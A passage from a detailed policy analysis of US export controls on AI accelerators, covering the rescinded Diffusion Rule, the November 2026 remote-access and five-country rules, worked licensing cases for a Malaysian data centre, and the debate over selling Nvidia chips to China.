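| European Union | AI factories, networks, cybersecurity and public services | EU funds, development banks and private investors | European security expectations; US licence conditions on many systems | Mostly Nvidia and AMD |

### The American licence inside other countries' packages

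Suppose Naver sells a Malaysian ministry a system that runs a Korean model and Korean cloud software on Nvidia accelerators. If Naver assembles the system in Korea, sending the accelerators to Malaysia is a re-export, which now normally needs a US licence. BIS would decide on the application while also giving priority to designated American packages, some of which may compete for the same customer.

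Korean-designed chips solve only part of this. Furiosa's RNGD accelerator has a published peak of 512 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, on a chip of about 653 square millimetres:

$$\text{TPP} = 512 \times 8 = 4{,}096 \qquad \text{performance density} = \frac{4{,}096}{653} \approx 6.3$$

The chip's TPP is below 4,800, but its performance density is above 5.92, which puts it in the most restricted class. TSMC makes it, so the foreign direct product rule can require a US licence for some destinations. ATOM, an older chip from another Korean company, Rebellions, has a TPP of 1,024 and falls below all these limits. Korea can therefore export its weaker accelerators freely, but may need a US licence for those that could compete with Nvidia's.

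A Korean or European package can still reduce a buyer's dependence on American companies. The buyer could contract with a Korean cloud company to hold its data, or use a French model that it can inspect and run itself, and neither the contract nor the model needs a chip licence. If the United States later refused a licence application, accelerators already installed would keep working, but the refusal would affect the buyer when it wanted to expand the system or replace worn-out chips.

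South Korea has some bargaining power because Nvidia relies heavily on memory from SK Hynix and Samsung, and the Netherlands has some through ASML. Either government could use this power to seek easier licensing for its own exporters, but a ministry in Malaysia would still rely on an agreement between two other governments.

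## How US chip controls apply to partner countries

The United States has twice written general rules for AI chips going to partner countries, in January 2025 and in November 2026. BIS abandoned the first before most companies had to comply with it. For the next 18 months, exporters, lawyers and officials disagreed about what the law required.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week in office. The rule required a licence for advanced AI chips going to any country, and relaxed or tightened that requirement depending on which of three tiers the country was in.

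| Tier | Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No national limit |
| 2 | Most other countries, including Malaysia, Singapore, India, the United Arab Emirates, Poland and Switzerland | 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027 |
| 3 | Country Group D:5 and Macau | Presumption of denial |

Nvidia's H100 and H200 both have a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832, so the limit for a second-tier country came to about 50,000 of either chip over three years. A government could double that limit by signing a security agreement with the United States.

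Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year per customer, or about 1,700 H100s, did not count towards the national limit. A trustworthy company from a second-tier country could apply for its own allowance, which rose to about 320,000 H100s per country by the end of 2027. The large cloud companies of the first tier could get a "universal" authorisation to build almost anywhere, but each could place no more than 25% of its total AI computing power outside its home and allied countries, according to the regulations republished by CustomsMobile. It could also place no more than 7% in any one second-tier country.

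BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* aimed to keep the largest AI training runs in the United States and close allies, and to prevent any second-tier country from building up a stock of chips that China could exploit. It also extended US jurisdiction to certain model weights produced abroad.

Many second-tier partners also considered themselves allies. Ten members of the European Union were in the first tier and 17 in the second, although all 27 share a single market. A cloud company could have built without limit in Germany but would have faced a cap in neighbouring Poland. The European Commission objected publicly. Nvidia and Oracle complained about lost sales and about the paperwork, which was considerable even for customers who were not under suspicion.

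Hawkins reported in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* (Bloomberg, June 2026) that the Trump administration disliked the rule partly for its complexity. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, BIS announced that it would not enforce them. It also released other guidance that day, including the warning about Huawei's Ascend chips that later complicated Malaysia's plans. Crowell & Moring pointed out in *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* that none of the licence exceptions for advanced chips would help a company covered by that warning.

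BIS promised a replacement for the Diffusion Rule. Hawkins reports that officials drafted one twice but issued neither version. The old text therefore stayed in the regulations, and CustomsMobile's copy still had the 25% condition in August 2026. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November.

### Did the controls on Chinese subsidiaries lapse?

A serious dispute arose because the US had not formally repealed a rule it had abandoned. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. The BIS text gave the example of a Chinese cloud provider operating in a country where other buyers needed no licence.

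For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule moved that requirement from its own place in the regulations into the section containing the new worldwide licence. BIS then stopped enforcing the worldwide licence without saying whether the older requirement still applied.

On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* confirmed that a Singapore or Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company still needed a licence. BIS reasoned that it had suspended only what the Diffusion Rule added, and the control on subsidiaries predated the rule. Operators of existing data centres could keep using their chips "until further notice", provided they otherwise followed the rules.

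Freifeld and Potkin (2026) reported for Reuters that BIS acted after an anonymous paper, "The floodgates have quietly opened", circulated in Washington. The paper argued that since May 2025 Chinese companies had been free to buy the best American chips through subsidiaries in most of the world. BIS maintained that no such gap had ever existed.

BIS has a good textual argument that buyers outside China with Chinese parent companies need a licence. Its January 2026 rule on sales to China, published in the Federal Register, "maintains a presumption of denial" for these buyers, which would make no sense if they didn't need one. Hawkins also found that some companies had kept applying for licences, for instance to ship Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia.

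The opposing argument is that no enforceable requirement remains for Chinese-owned customers outside the 45 or so countries covered by chip controls since 2023. In May 2025 exporters generally understood that BIS would keep enforcing the controls for those countries, but BIS did not mention Chinese-owned customers in other countries. Some Trump administration officials and export control lawyers privately drew this conclusion from the omission. According to the anonymous paper, which gave no evidence, BIS confirmed it to a company in a written opinion in spring 2026. A BIS official told Hawkins that the paper's claim was false. When Hawkins asked whether BIS had confirmed the gap in any other written form, the official said the agency was reviewing its records.

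If the gap was real, it would have helped the companies that build Nvidia and AMD chips into servers, which is how most customers buy them. Nvidia and AMD could not have used it themselves, because BIS had imposed separate restrictions on each. Nvidia said its partners had always acted as if the requirement applied.

Nobody has established how many chips, if any, were sold this way. One industry source told Freifeld and Potkin that it was hundreds of thousands, and Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought Chinese companies had "very likely" bought at scale. Hawkins reported a few days later that it was unclear whether any such sales had happened. Hundreds of thousands of chips would be enough for several very large data centres, and one unnamed person's estimate is weak evidence for a figure that large.

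The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, read the guidance as an admission of failure. Because the guidance let existing chips stay in use, FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) inferred that American firms had sold them "illicitly". It also blamed a loophole that BIS had created. These two claims are hard to reconcile, since a sale through a genuine loophole would have been legal. BIS may have let the chips stay in use only to avoid shutting down data centres over a point on which its own colleagues disagreed.

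Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance more modestly, as resolving an ambiguity, which seems about right. BIS probably had the better reading of the law, at least from January 2026. But it would have trouble punishing a server maker for a sale in the autumn of 2025, because the company could point to officials who read the law the other way at the time. The November rule removes the doubt for future sales by restating the requirement and deleting the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence.

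### Renting chips in the November 2026 rule

A Chinese company that could not buy accelerators in Malaysia could still rent them there. BIS had issued opinions in 2009 and 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026).

The November rule does not declare renting to be an export. It controls the chips according to how the data centre will use them. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that:

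1. the advanced chips, or servers containing them, are going to a data centre, in whatever country; and
2. the data centre will give companies based in a D:5 country or Macau, or with an ultimate parent there, access to more than 12 million TPP in total.

The rule on renting chips applies in Germany and Japan as much as in Malaysia. It covers both direct and indirect access, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it just by renting through a reseller in Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security will review licence applications case by case. This is more lenient than the treatment of purchases, because a Chinese company that tries to own the chips outside China has faced a presumption of denial. Renting a modest number of chips requires no licence.

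The control also continues after delivery. If a data centre takes on a large Chinese customer two years later, its owner or operator has to get a licence, even if they had no part in the original export. US export law normally exempts foreign-made products that contain only a little American content. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), that exemption does not apply here, so an American accelerator stays under the rule when someone builds it into a foreign server.

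Operators must add up computing power across "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. Without this provision, a cloud company could put 300 chips for a Chinese customer in each of ten connected buildings without exceeding the limit at any of them. A customer could still rent from ten unconnected companies and stay below the limit at each. The customer would struggle to train one large model that way, because the chips need fast links to one another, but could quite easily serve a finished model to users, since each site can answer requests by itself.

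Commercial recommender systems are exempt. These programs choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social media company shows next, and BIS considers them a lesser threat. ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, runs recommenders on a huge scale, but it also develops large language models, and the same accelerators can run both. A data centre that relies on the exemption therefore needs a way to know what its customer is running, but cloud companies usually promise not to look at what customers run.

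Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, which by calendar days means until 17 February 2027. An operator that carries on without one will "face future export restrictions". The United States can stop the operator from buying more chips, but it cannot easily switch off those already in a Malaysian data centre.

The legality of past services is more contentious. Morrison Foerster writes that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of data centres that had already been renting to Chinese companies. An operator accused over a 2025 contract would presumably cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions first in its defence.

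### How many chips make 12 million TPP

The limit is easier to judge as a number of accelerators. Using the published peak rate without sparsity, as the chip rules require, Nvidia's B200 has

$$\text{TPP} = 4{,}500 \times 8 = 36{,}000 \qquad \frac{12{,}000{,}000}{36{,}000} \approx 333.3$$

An operator could therefore rent up to 333 B200s to Chinese companies without a licence. The same calculation gives these limits for other chips.

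| Accelerator | Peak rate at 8 bits (trillions of operations a second) | TPP | Most chips below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 757 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 573 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 333 |

The number is even lower for Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. The company's published training speeds imply a TPP of about 140,000 per chip, so up to 85 chips, little more than one full rack, would stay below the limit.

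BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from renting enough power to train advanced models. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, gives a rough idea of what the limit still allows. The company reported using 2.788 million hours of computing on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links and the same arithmetic speed. On 757 H100s that would take

$$\frac{2{,}788{,}000}{757} \approx 3{,}683 \text{ hours}$$

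or about five months. A Chinese developer could thus repeat a leading training run of two years ago without anyone applying for a licence, if it was patient. It could not come close to the largest runs of 2026, which use tens of thousands of newer chips or more.

BIS may still change the limit. It issued the document as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it, and Johnson notes that the department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the limit and on how operators must add up their sites. It is unclear whether a cloud provider must count many small customers together. BIS's introduction refers to computing for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another, so a provider with 30 small Chinese customers would be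 wise to count them together for now.

### The five countries

The other main control depends on where the chips go. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the end customer is. The rule came out while US officials were looking into whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had passed Nvidia chips to China. The commerce secretary can add further countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

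Besides the licence requirements for these five, BIS restored those that had applied since 2023 to countries in three of its groups, which cover China, most of the Middle East and parts of Central Asia. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt are among them. For many other partners, including Japan, Kenya and Chile, the destination alone does not create a licence requirement, but the controls on Chinese-owned buyers and on remote access still apply.

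BIS has dropped the Diffusion Rule's national limits and the controls on model weights, but it has kept the provision that extended the foreign direct product rule for AI chips to every destination. Morrison Foerster calls the decision to keep it a major development. Under this provision, accelerators made in Taiwan can remain subject to US law whether they go to Johor or to Japan.

Companies based in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, do not need the new licence for chips they receive in the five countries, but the shipments must be reported. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes monthly reports by the American companies, while Morrison Foerster says that whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must report them. Morrison Foerster's account is more precise, and it makes practical sense because the exporter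 knows what it has shipped. Chips already in transit when the rule took effect could also complete the journey without a licence within 30 days, under certain conditions.

BIS will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower standing in the export control system. Companies and individuals involved could face temporary export bans or be added to the Entity List, a register of foreign parties that generally need a licence to receive American goods. Import restrictions are an unusual penalty in this context. They would hurt exporters of unrelated goods, such as furniture or palm oil, and so give the government of a country that exports heavily to the United States a reason to police its data centres.

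### Chip factories

Partner countries that design chips face another change. According to Hawkins, it emerged in 2024 that TSMC had made millions of processors for a company that passed them to Huawei. BIS responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires factories and the firms that package finished chips to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI accelerator unless they can show otherwise. They can do this, for example, through the designer's approved status or with evidence that the chip has too few transistors to be one.

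Saif Khan, who worked on this rule in the Biden administration, argued in 2026 that it had lost much of its force because it depended on a licence requirement in the unenforced Diffusion Rule. BIS also denied this. The November rule gives the factory controls a firmer basis and leaves designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips with fewer ways to overcome the presumption. A start-up in Singapore that designs an advanced processor for cars may now have to persuade TSMC, and perhaps BIS, that it is not making an AI accelerator.

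### One data centre with four possible owners

Suppose someone plans a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor with 5,000 B200s. Its total computing power would be

$$5{,}000 \times 36{,}000 = 180 \text{ million TPP}$$

Under the Diffusion Rule, the project would have used about 23% of Malaysia's three-year national limit, unless the owner had its own authorisation. Under the November rule, the project's size matters less than who owns the chips and who rents them. The table assumes that no owner has a Chinese parent company.

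| Owner of the chips | Licence to bring them into Malaysia? | Licence because of Chinese customers? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) US cloud company | No, if the required reports go in | Only if they get more than 12 million TPP |
| (b) Malaysian company | Yes | Only if they get more than 12 million TPP |
| (c) Malaysian company renting 2,000 chips to a Chinese developer | Yes | Yes |
| (d) Member of a designated American package | No if its ultimate parent is American; otherwise yes | Same test as for the others |

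**(a) The US cloud company** can order its servers and install them when they arrive. It must check who its customers are and who owns them, and ensure that the shipment reports reach BIS. The remote access limit may be harder for it than for a local rival, because large clouds connect their data centres in many countries. If those count as linked, the company's Chinese customers share one allowance of 333 B200s across all of them. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with many sites consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

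**(b) The Malaysian company** needs a licence before any chips ship, even if all its customers are Malaysian hospitals. In practice its server supplier will probably apply, using ownership records, details of the site and a description of the intended customers. BIS can approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions such as inspections. An American executive order from 1995 sets 90 days as the limit for deciding an application or sending it up to the president, but the clock can stop while officials wait for information. If the company could rent out every chip at an assumed $3 an hour, each 30 days of delay would cost it

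$$5{,}000 \times 24 \times 30 \times \$3 = \$10.8 \text{ million}$$

in revenue. The American company next door would be earning that money already. Lenders will notice the difference too, since a bank is unlikely to finance a building for 5,000 accelerators before it knows whether they can come.

**(c) The company with a Chinese customer** needs permission on both grounds. The 2,000 chips it plans to rent out amount to 72 million TPP, six times the limit. Its supplier would have to explain the arrangement in the application, and BIS would consider who the developer is and what it wants to do. If the customer wanted the chips only for a shopping site's recommendations, the exemption would remove only the second ground. Alternatively, the company could reduce the contract to 333 chips and seek other customers for the rest.

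If the company had obtained its chips in 2025 and already had the Chinese developer as a customer when the rule came out, it would need a licence by 17 February to keep the contract. If instead it obtains its chips in 2027 for Malaysian customers and signs the developer a year later, it will need a new licence for the change of use. A US cloud company that rented 2,000 chips to the same developer would also need a licence, so American ownership gives no advantage under this part of the rule.

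**(d) The package member** gains only the prospect of a faster licence review from its designation. If an American cloud company in the consortium owns the chips and rents computing to a Malaysian ministry, it can rely on the same exemption as any other American owner. If a Malaysian telecoms company in the same consortium wants to own the chips, the exporter needs a licence.

The rule therefore treats (a) and (b) differently even when the building, chips and customers are identical. BIS makes this distinction because it can demand records from a US-based company, and fine it, far more easily than a company in Johor, and because it receives regular reports in place of a licence. But the exemption depends on where a company is based, so an American firm with poor customer checks can avoid the licence requirement while a careful Malaysian firm cannot.

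It also gives local companies an incentive to sell control to American companies. A Malaysian data-centre developer could form a joint venture under an American ultimate parent, and the venture would receive the chips without a licence. Or the developer could own only the land, building and power supply, and let an American cloud company own the accelerators inside. In either case, Malaysia would get the construction work and some of the rent, but an American company would decide how to use the chips.

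The export programme invites governments to build sovereign AI on American technology, but a government that wants to own its accelerators needs a licence, while one that rents them from an American cloud does not. Malaysia's American-backed AI system may be an early test. If Amazon Web Services owns the chips, the ordinary exemption is enough to fulfil the promise that US restrictions will not affect the project, but if the Malaysian government owns them, the US government still has to issue a licence.

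## The case for selling American AI widely

Supporters of selling American AI widely think friendly countries should seldom need a licence for American chips, and should get one quickly when they do. The White House explained the reasoning in *America's AI Action Plan*, released in July 2025, writing that the country must "drive adoption of American AI systems, computing hardware, and standards throughout the world". Failing to meet foreign demand "would be an unforced error", according to the plan's full text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), because buyers would turn to America's rivals.

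David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, complained that the AI Diffusion Rule had "made diffusion a bad word", according to Wccftech. He proposed judging the AI race by market share, and said the United States would have won if American technology had about 80% of the world market in five years.

Some advocates of this view profit from the sales. Nvidia profits directly, and Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, argued for the sales more energetically than anyone else. TechNet, which opposes several proposed chip controls, is a trade association of technology companies. The Center for Data Innovation sells nothing, but it is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a non-profit think tank that has taken money from technology companies. The US government also has a stake because it arranged to collect a share of some sales to China.

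### The argument in four steps

1. Early infrastructure choices last. A country that builds its first large data centres around one supplier also trains its engineers on that supplier's tools.
2. Software and skills tie users to the hardware. The platform with the most developers gains "powerful lock in", as Sacks told the radio host Hugh Hewitt in *David Sacks, President Trump’s Czar On AI* (2025).
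3. Revenue pays for the next generation of chips. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Jensen Huang*, an interview from April 2026, that suppliers invest in new capacity for Nvidia because they know it can sell what they make.
4. A refused buyer funds a rival. If Huawei wins the order instead, it gets money for its next chip and a customer to show to others. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, argued that even exports to China slow Huawei down by reducing its revenue, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025).

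Huang cited telecoms as a warning, saying that bad policy had pushed the American industry out of most of the world. That account is doubtful, because Lucent and Motorola had merged or sold their network businesses by 2011 mostly for commercial reasons. But telecoms does support the claim that early choices last, since governments that later chose to remove Huawei's equipment have needed years, and often public money, to do it.

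The claim about revenue is weaker now. Huang told Patel that Nvidia had "a shortage of GPUs". A company that can sell every chip it makes loses little when one market closes, because it can sell them elsewhere. Revenue from new markets would matter more in a slump, or to a smaller company such as AMD.

### How CUDA ties users to Nvidia's chips

CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, consists of an extended version of the C++ programming language, a compiler and a large collection of ready-made routines. Most AI developers never use it directly. They describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which passes each operation to a kernel, a small program that runs across thousands of the chip's arithmetic units at once. Nvidia's engineers have spent almost 20 years writing and tuning kernels for the company's chips.

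Moving a model to another company's accelerator takes several kinds of work:

- Engineers first point the framework at the new chip. This can take an afternoon if the chip's maker supports every operation in the model.
- They then replace kernels that are missing or slow. A good kernel fits the size of a chip's internal memory and the blocks of numbers it multiplies at once, so a straight translation may give correct answers at a fraction of the speed.
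- A large model runs across many chips, and an Nvidia library called NCCL moves data between them. Another maker has its own library and network, so engineers may have to divide the model differently.
- Finally, they test everything again. Chips round numbers in slightly different ways, and small differences can upset a training run.

A buyer who leaves Nvidia also loses the help of its engineers, who Huang said often double the speed of an AI lab's software. He said several hundred million Nvidia GPUs are in use, including some in every major cloud, so a developer who writes for CUDA can expect the program to run almost anywhere. That attracts more developers, whose software makes the chips more attractive to other buyers.

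Patel objected that the biggest customers have already learned to use other chips. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia, and Google relies mainly on its own. Huang called Anthropic "a unique instance, not a trend", and insisted that switching takes "a lot of work".

They could both be right, because the cost of moving is mostly fixed. Let *F* be that cost, *C* the buyer's yearly spending on computing, *s* the share of spending that the new chip would save and *T* the number of years the buyer would use it. Moving pays if

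$$s \times C \times T > F$$

Suppose the work takes 50 engineers a year and costs $20 million, and the new chip saves 20% for three years. Then the buyer breaks even at

$$C = \frac{\$20 \text{ million}}{0.20 \times 3} \approx \$33 \text{ million a year}$$

With these invented figures, an AI lab that spends $1 billion a year would save $600 million and should move. A ministry that spends $5 million would save $3 million, far less than moving would cost.

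Lock-in should therefore be strongest among the smaller foreign customers that the American programme hopes to reach, who mostly want a model that works when they install it. It should be weakest among companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, which would be Nvidia's main customers in China. AI is also making it easier to switch chips. Patel pointed out that AI is well suited to writing kernels, because a computer can check whether a kernel works and how fast it runs. But Nvidia also uses AI to write kernels, so its software should keep improving.

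Huang worried most about open-weight models, which anyone can download. If a Chinese developer tunes a leading one for Huawei's chips, people in other countries may get the best results by running it on Huawei hardware. "The day that DeepSeek comes out on Huawei first" would be "a horrible outcome for our nation", he said. Patel doubted that this would lock anyone in, since engineers can adapt an open model to other chips. He also said that Chinese companies had learned to compete with Tesla and the iPhone while both were on sale in China. Huang replied that switching computers is much harder than switching cars, and cited the x86 and Arm processor families, which have both lasted for decades. But Apple moved its Mac computers from x86 to Arm in a few years, because it was large enough to pay for the work.

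### What the view implies for policy

If market share is the aim, a licence requirement is justified only when it prevents more harm than it causes by delaying or losing sales. Advocates therefore want few licence requirements for friendly countries and quick decisions where a licence is still needed.

Supporters of wide sales also want the export programme to help companies without controlling their access to foreign markets. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to International Trade Administration Regarding the American AI Exports Program* (2025) warned against making the programme a "gatekeeper". Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were already building full-stack systems abroad, and a new government channel might slow them down. The centre wanted officials to concentrate on markets where companies want to sell but financing, risk or regulation stands in the way, and on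 markets where the United States has strategic reasons to be present but companies see little profit.

The final design follows much of this advice, since companies can still export without joining the programme. The centre also wanted partner governments to promise not to exclude American companies or favour domestic ones. That promise would be difficult for a country building sovereign AI mainly to support its own industry.

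Supporters disagree about how much security policy should accompany wider sales. The White House's Action Plan proposed exploring location checks on advanced chips and watching more closely for diversion. Liz O'Bagy, TechNet's director of federal policy, opposed a bill that would make location tracking compulsory, and warned that cloud companies would struggle to verify remote users. She argued that more restriction "does not automatically mean more security" and preferred to give BIS more money and technical staff to enforce existing rules.

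The November 2026 rule went against much of this view, although the Bureau of Industry and Security repeated in its announcement that the United States is "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology". Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies expect the rule to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, expects other customers to make up the difference because the company has a backlog of orders for its newer chips. If she is right, Nvidia will lose some market share abroad but little of the money it needs for research.

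### Selling to China: the H20

Some holders of this view would sell to China as well. Nvidia designed the H20 for that market after the 2023 rule. Its published peak is 296 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, so

$$\text{TPP} = 296 \times 8 = 2{,}368$$

Even the lighter restrictions start at a TPP of 2,400 for a chip of that size. The H20 is slow at arithmetic, but its fast memory makes it much better at running trained models than its TPP suggests.

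The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July after intense lobbying by Huang, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The administration also let AMD resume sales of a similar chip, the MI308, and then announced that it would take 15% of the revenue from both. Lowe (2025) reported in *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* that Sacks called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and wanted it to win customers from Huawei.

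By September, Chinese officials had told the country's large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025. That month, Huang said the company had gone "from 95% market share to 0%" in China and blamed American policymakers, according to Fortune (2025). American policymakers had started the decline, but by then the Chinese government was also keeping Nvidia out.

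### Selling to China: the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP. The limits on TPP and memory speed in the January 2026 rule admit the H200 and AMD's MI325X to case-by-case review, but not Nvidia's B200. Besides independent testing, the other main conditions are:

- Total shipments of a product to China, measured in TPP, may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States.
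- The seller must certify that the exports will not delay American orders.
- The buyer must have adequate security procedures and may not put the chips to military use.

The government also charges a 25% tariff when the chips arrive from Taiwan, before they go on to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why officials replaced the earlier 15% charge with a tariff on imports. Axios had already pointed out that taking a share of sales fits badly with the argument that American chipmakers need the revenue.

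| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Memory speed (gigabytes a second) | 4,000 | 4,800 |
| US decision | Stopped in April 2025, allowed from July | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |
| US government's share | 15% of revenue | 25% import tariff |
| Chinese response | Officials told large companies not to buy | Officials limited imports, with first deliveries in August 2026 |

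Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). In August Beijing issued import licences for the first shipments. Each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Those chips were to go to Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them, Tom's Hardware reported in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

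Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Several Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 waited in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. At an assumed $30,000 each, the waiting chips would be worth

$$600{,}000 \times \$30{,}000 = \$18 \text{ billion}$$

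This is hard to reconcile with $2.4 billion of sales, so either the buyers had not yet paid for most of the chips or the estimate is too high.

On 17 November, Kress said Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Huang had resigned the week before, and CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* describes increased scrutiny of the company's China business. Technopolis News interprets the halt as Nvidia choosing to abandon the market, but Beijing's import limits could explain it equally well.

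In early December 2026 a company could therefore still apply to sell H200s to China, while applications to sell more powerful chips, such as the B200, faced a presumption of denial. Nvidia was not shipping either kind to China.

### Why the case for partners does not settle the case for China

The arguments for selling chips to Malaysia and to China both rely on lock-in, but they have different premises. The premises for Malaysia are that its government is not a rival, that it might otherwise buy from Huawei, and that most of the chips will stay with the customers who ordered them. If these premises hold, an extra American data centre there is a gain in itself, even if lock-in is weak.

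Selling chips to China gives the extra computing power to the United States' main competitor. An advocate of these sales has to show that Chinese dependence on CUDA, together with Huawei's lost sales, is worth more to the United States than the computing power is to China. The argument also requires the Chinese government to let its companies become dependent. Sacks admitted to Hewitt that it probably would not, because it wanted "to be independent".

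Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition* reports that Sacks saw "good arguments" against selling China the most advanced chips, but thought the United States would regret restricting sales to everyone else. The Action Plan combines exports to allies with a policy of "denying our foreign adversaries access" to advanced computing. Someone could also support sales to China while wanting tighter controls on partners, for example to let China buy older chips but stop the newest ones from reaching it through Malaysia. American policy came close to this in November 2026.

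Huang and Sacks reply that the two markets are connected. Sacks expects Huawei to use a protected home market to grow, cut its costs and then sell cheap chips worldwide. On this view, selling H200s in China would help Nvidia keep customers in countries such as Malaysia. Huang added that nobody was proposing to send China everything, and that American companies would get the newest chips first and have more of them, while China's developers would keep writing software for Nvidia's chips.

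This reply is reasonable in the long run, because Huawei will invest less in new capacity if it expects to compete with Nvidia at home. In the short run, the reply holds only if Huawei has chips it cannot sell. If Huawei can already sell everything it makes, each H200 sold to China adds to the country's computing power without taking a customer from Huawei. Huang told Patel that China already had plenty of chips, but also that Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's because they were better. Patel answered that better chips mean more computing power, and so better models. Congress is considering bills to limit such sales for this reason.

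Beijing's refusals have further weakened the link between American export licences and Huawei's sales, because licensed chips cannot displace Huawei's if Chinese officials stop them at the border. Washington has offered China older chips since July 2025, but for most of that time the Chinese government has kept much of the market for domestic suppliers.

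## The case for restricting chips first

Most people who would restrict chips first also want to sell American AI abroad, but they differ from Huang and Sacks over priorities. They think the government should first keep Chinese developers from using American accelerators, and then sell as widely as that allows. Members of Congress in both parties hold this view, as do the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, another Washington think tank) and several former Trump officials.

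This side has commercial interests too. Khawam (2026) points out in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that chipmakers profit from sales to China, while American AI developers compete with the Chinese companies that would use the chips. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, has compared such sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

### The compute gap

David Feith, a former National Security Council official, gave one of the fullest versions of the argument in *AI and the American Dream* (2026), his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. It has four steps:

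1. Computing power limits what an AI developer can do. More accelerators allow larger models, more experiments and more users.
2. China makes too few good accelerators. Feith put Nvidia's best chips at five to eight times the power of Huawei's, and Huawei's 2026 output at 1% to 2% of American AI computing capacity.
3. An extra chip therefore matters more to China than to the United States.
4. Export promotion must not give Chinese developers new ways to get chips.

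The third step follows from the production estimates Feith cited, which come from the Institute for Progress (IFP). It expected the United States to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s (an advanced Nvidia chip) in 2026, and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000. For a shipment of 100,000 B300s,

$$\frac{100{,}000}{6{,}890{,}000} \approx 1.5\% \qquad \frac{100{,}000}{160{,}000} \approx 63\% \qquad \frac{100{,}000}{62{,}000} \approx 161\%$$

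The shipment would use 1.5% of a year's American production, but would equal at least 63% of Huawei's.

The January 2026 rule on H200 sales would allow much larger shipments. It caps sales to China at half of US sales, which Khawam says lets China buy nearly 900,000 H200s or equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were likely to make that year. Buying them all would triple China's supply of new chips. Beijing's import limits have kept deliveries far lower. Feith said the low deliveries in the early months may have been due as much to Chinese resistance as to US restraint.

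Chinese companies agree that they are short of chips. In January 2026 Alibaba's top AI scientist gave at most a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, and blamed the lack of computing power. Executives may exaggerate a shortage to win help from their government. Smuggling is better evidence, because people take legal risks to do it. Feith cited an estimate that about a third of China's computing power comes from smuggled chips.

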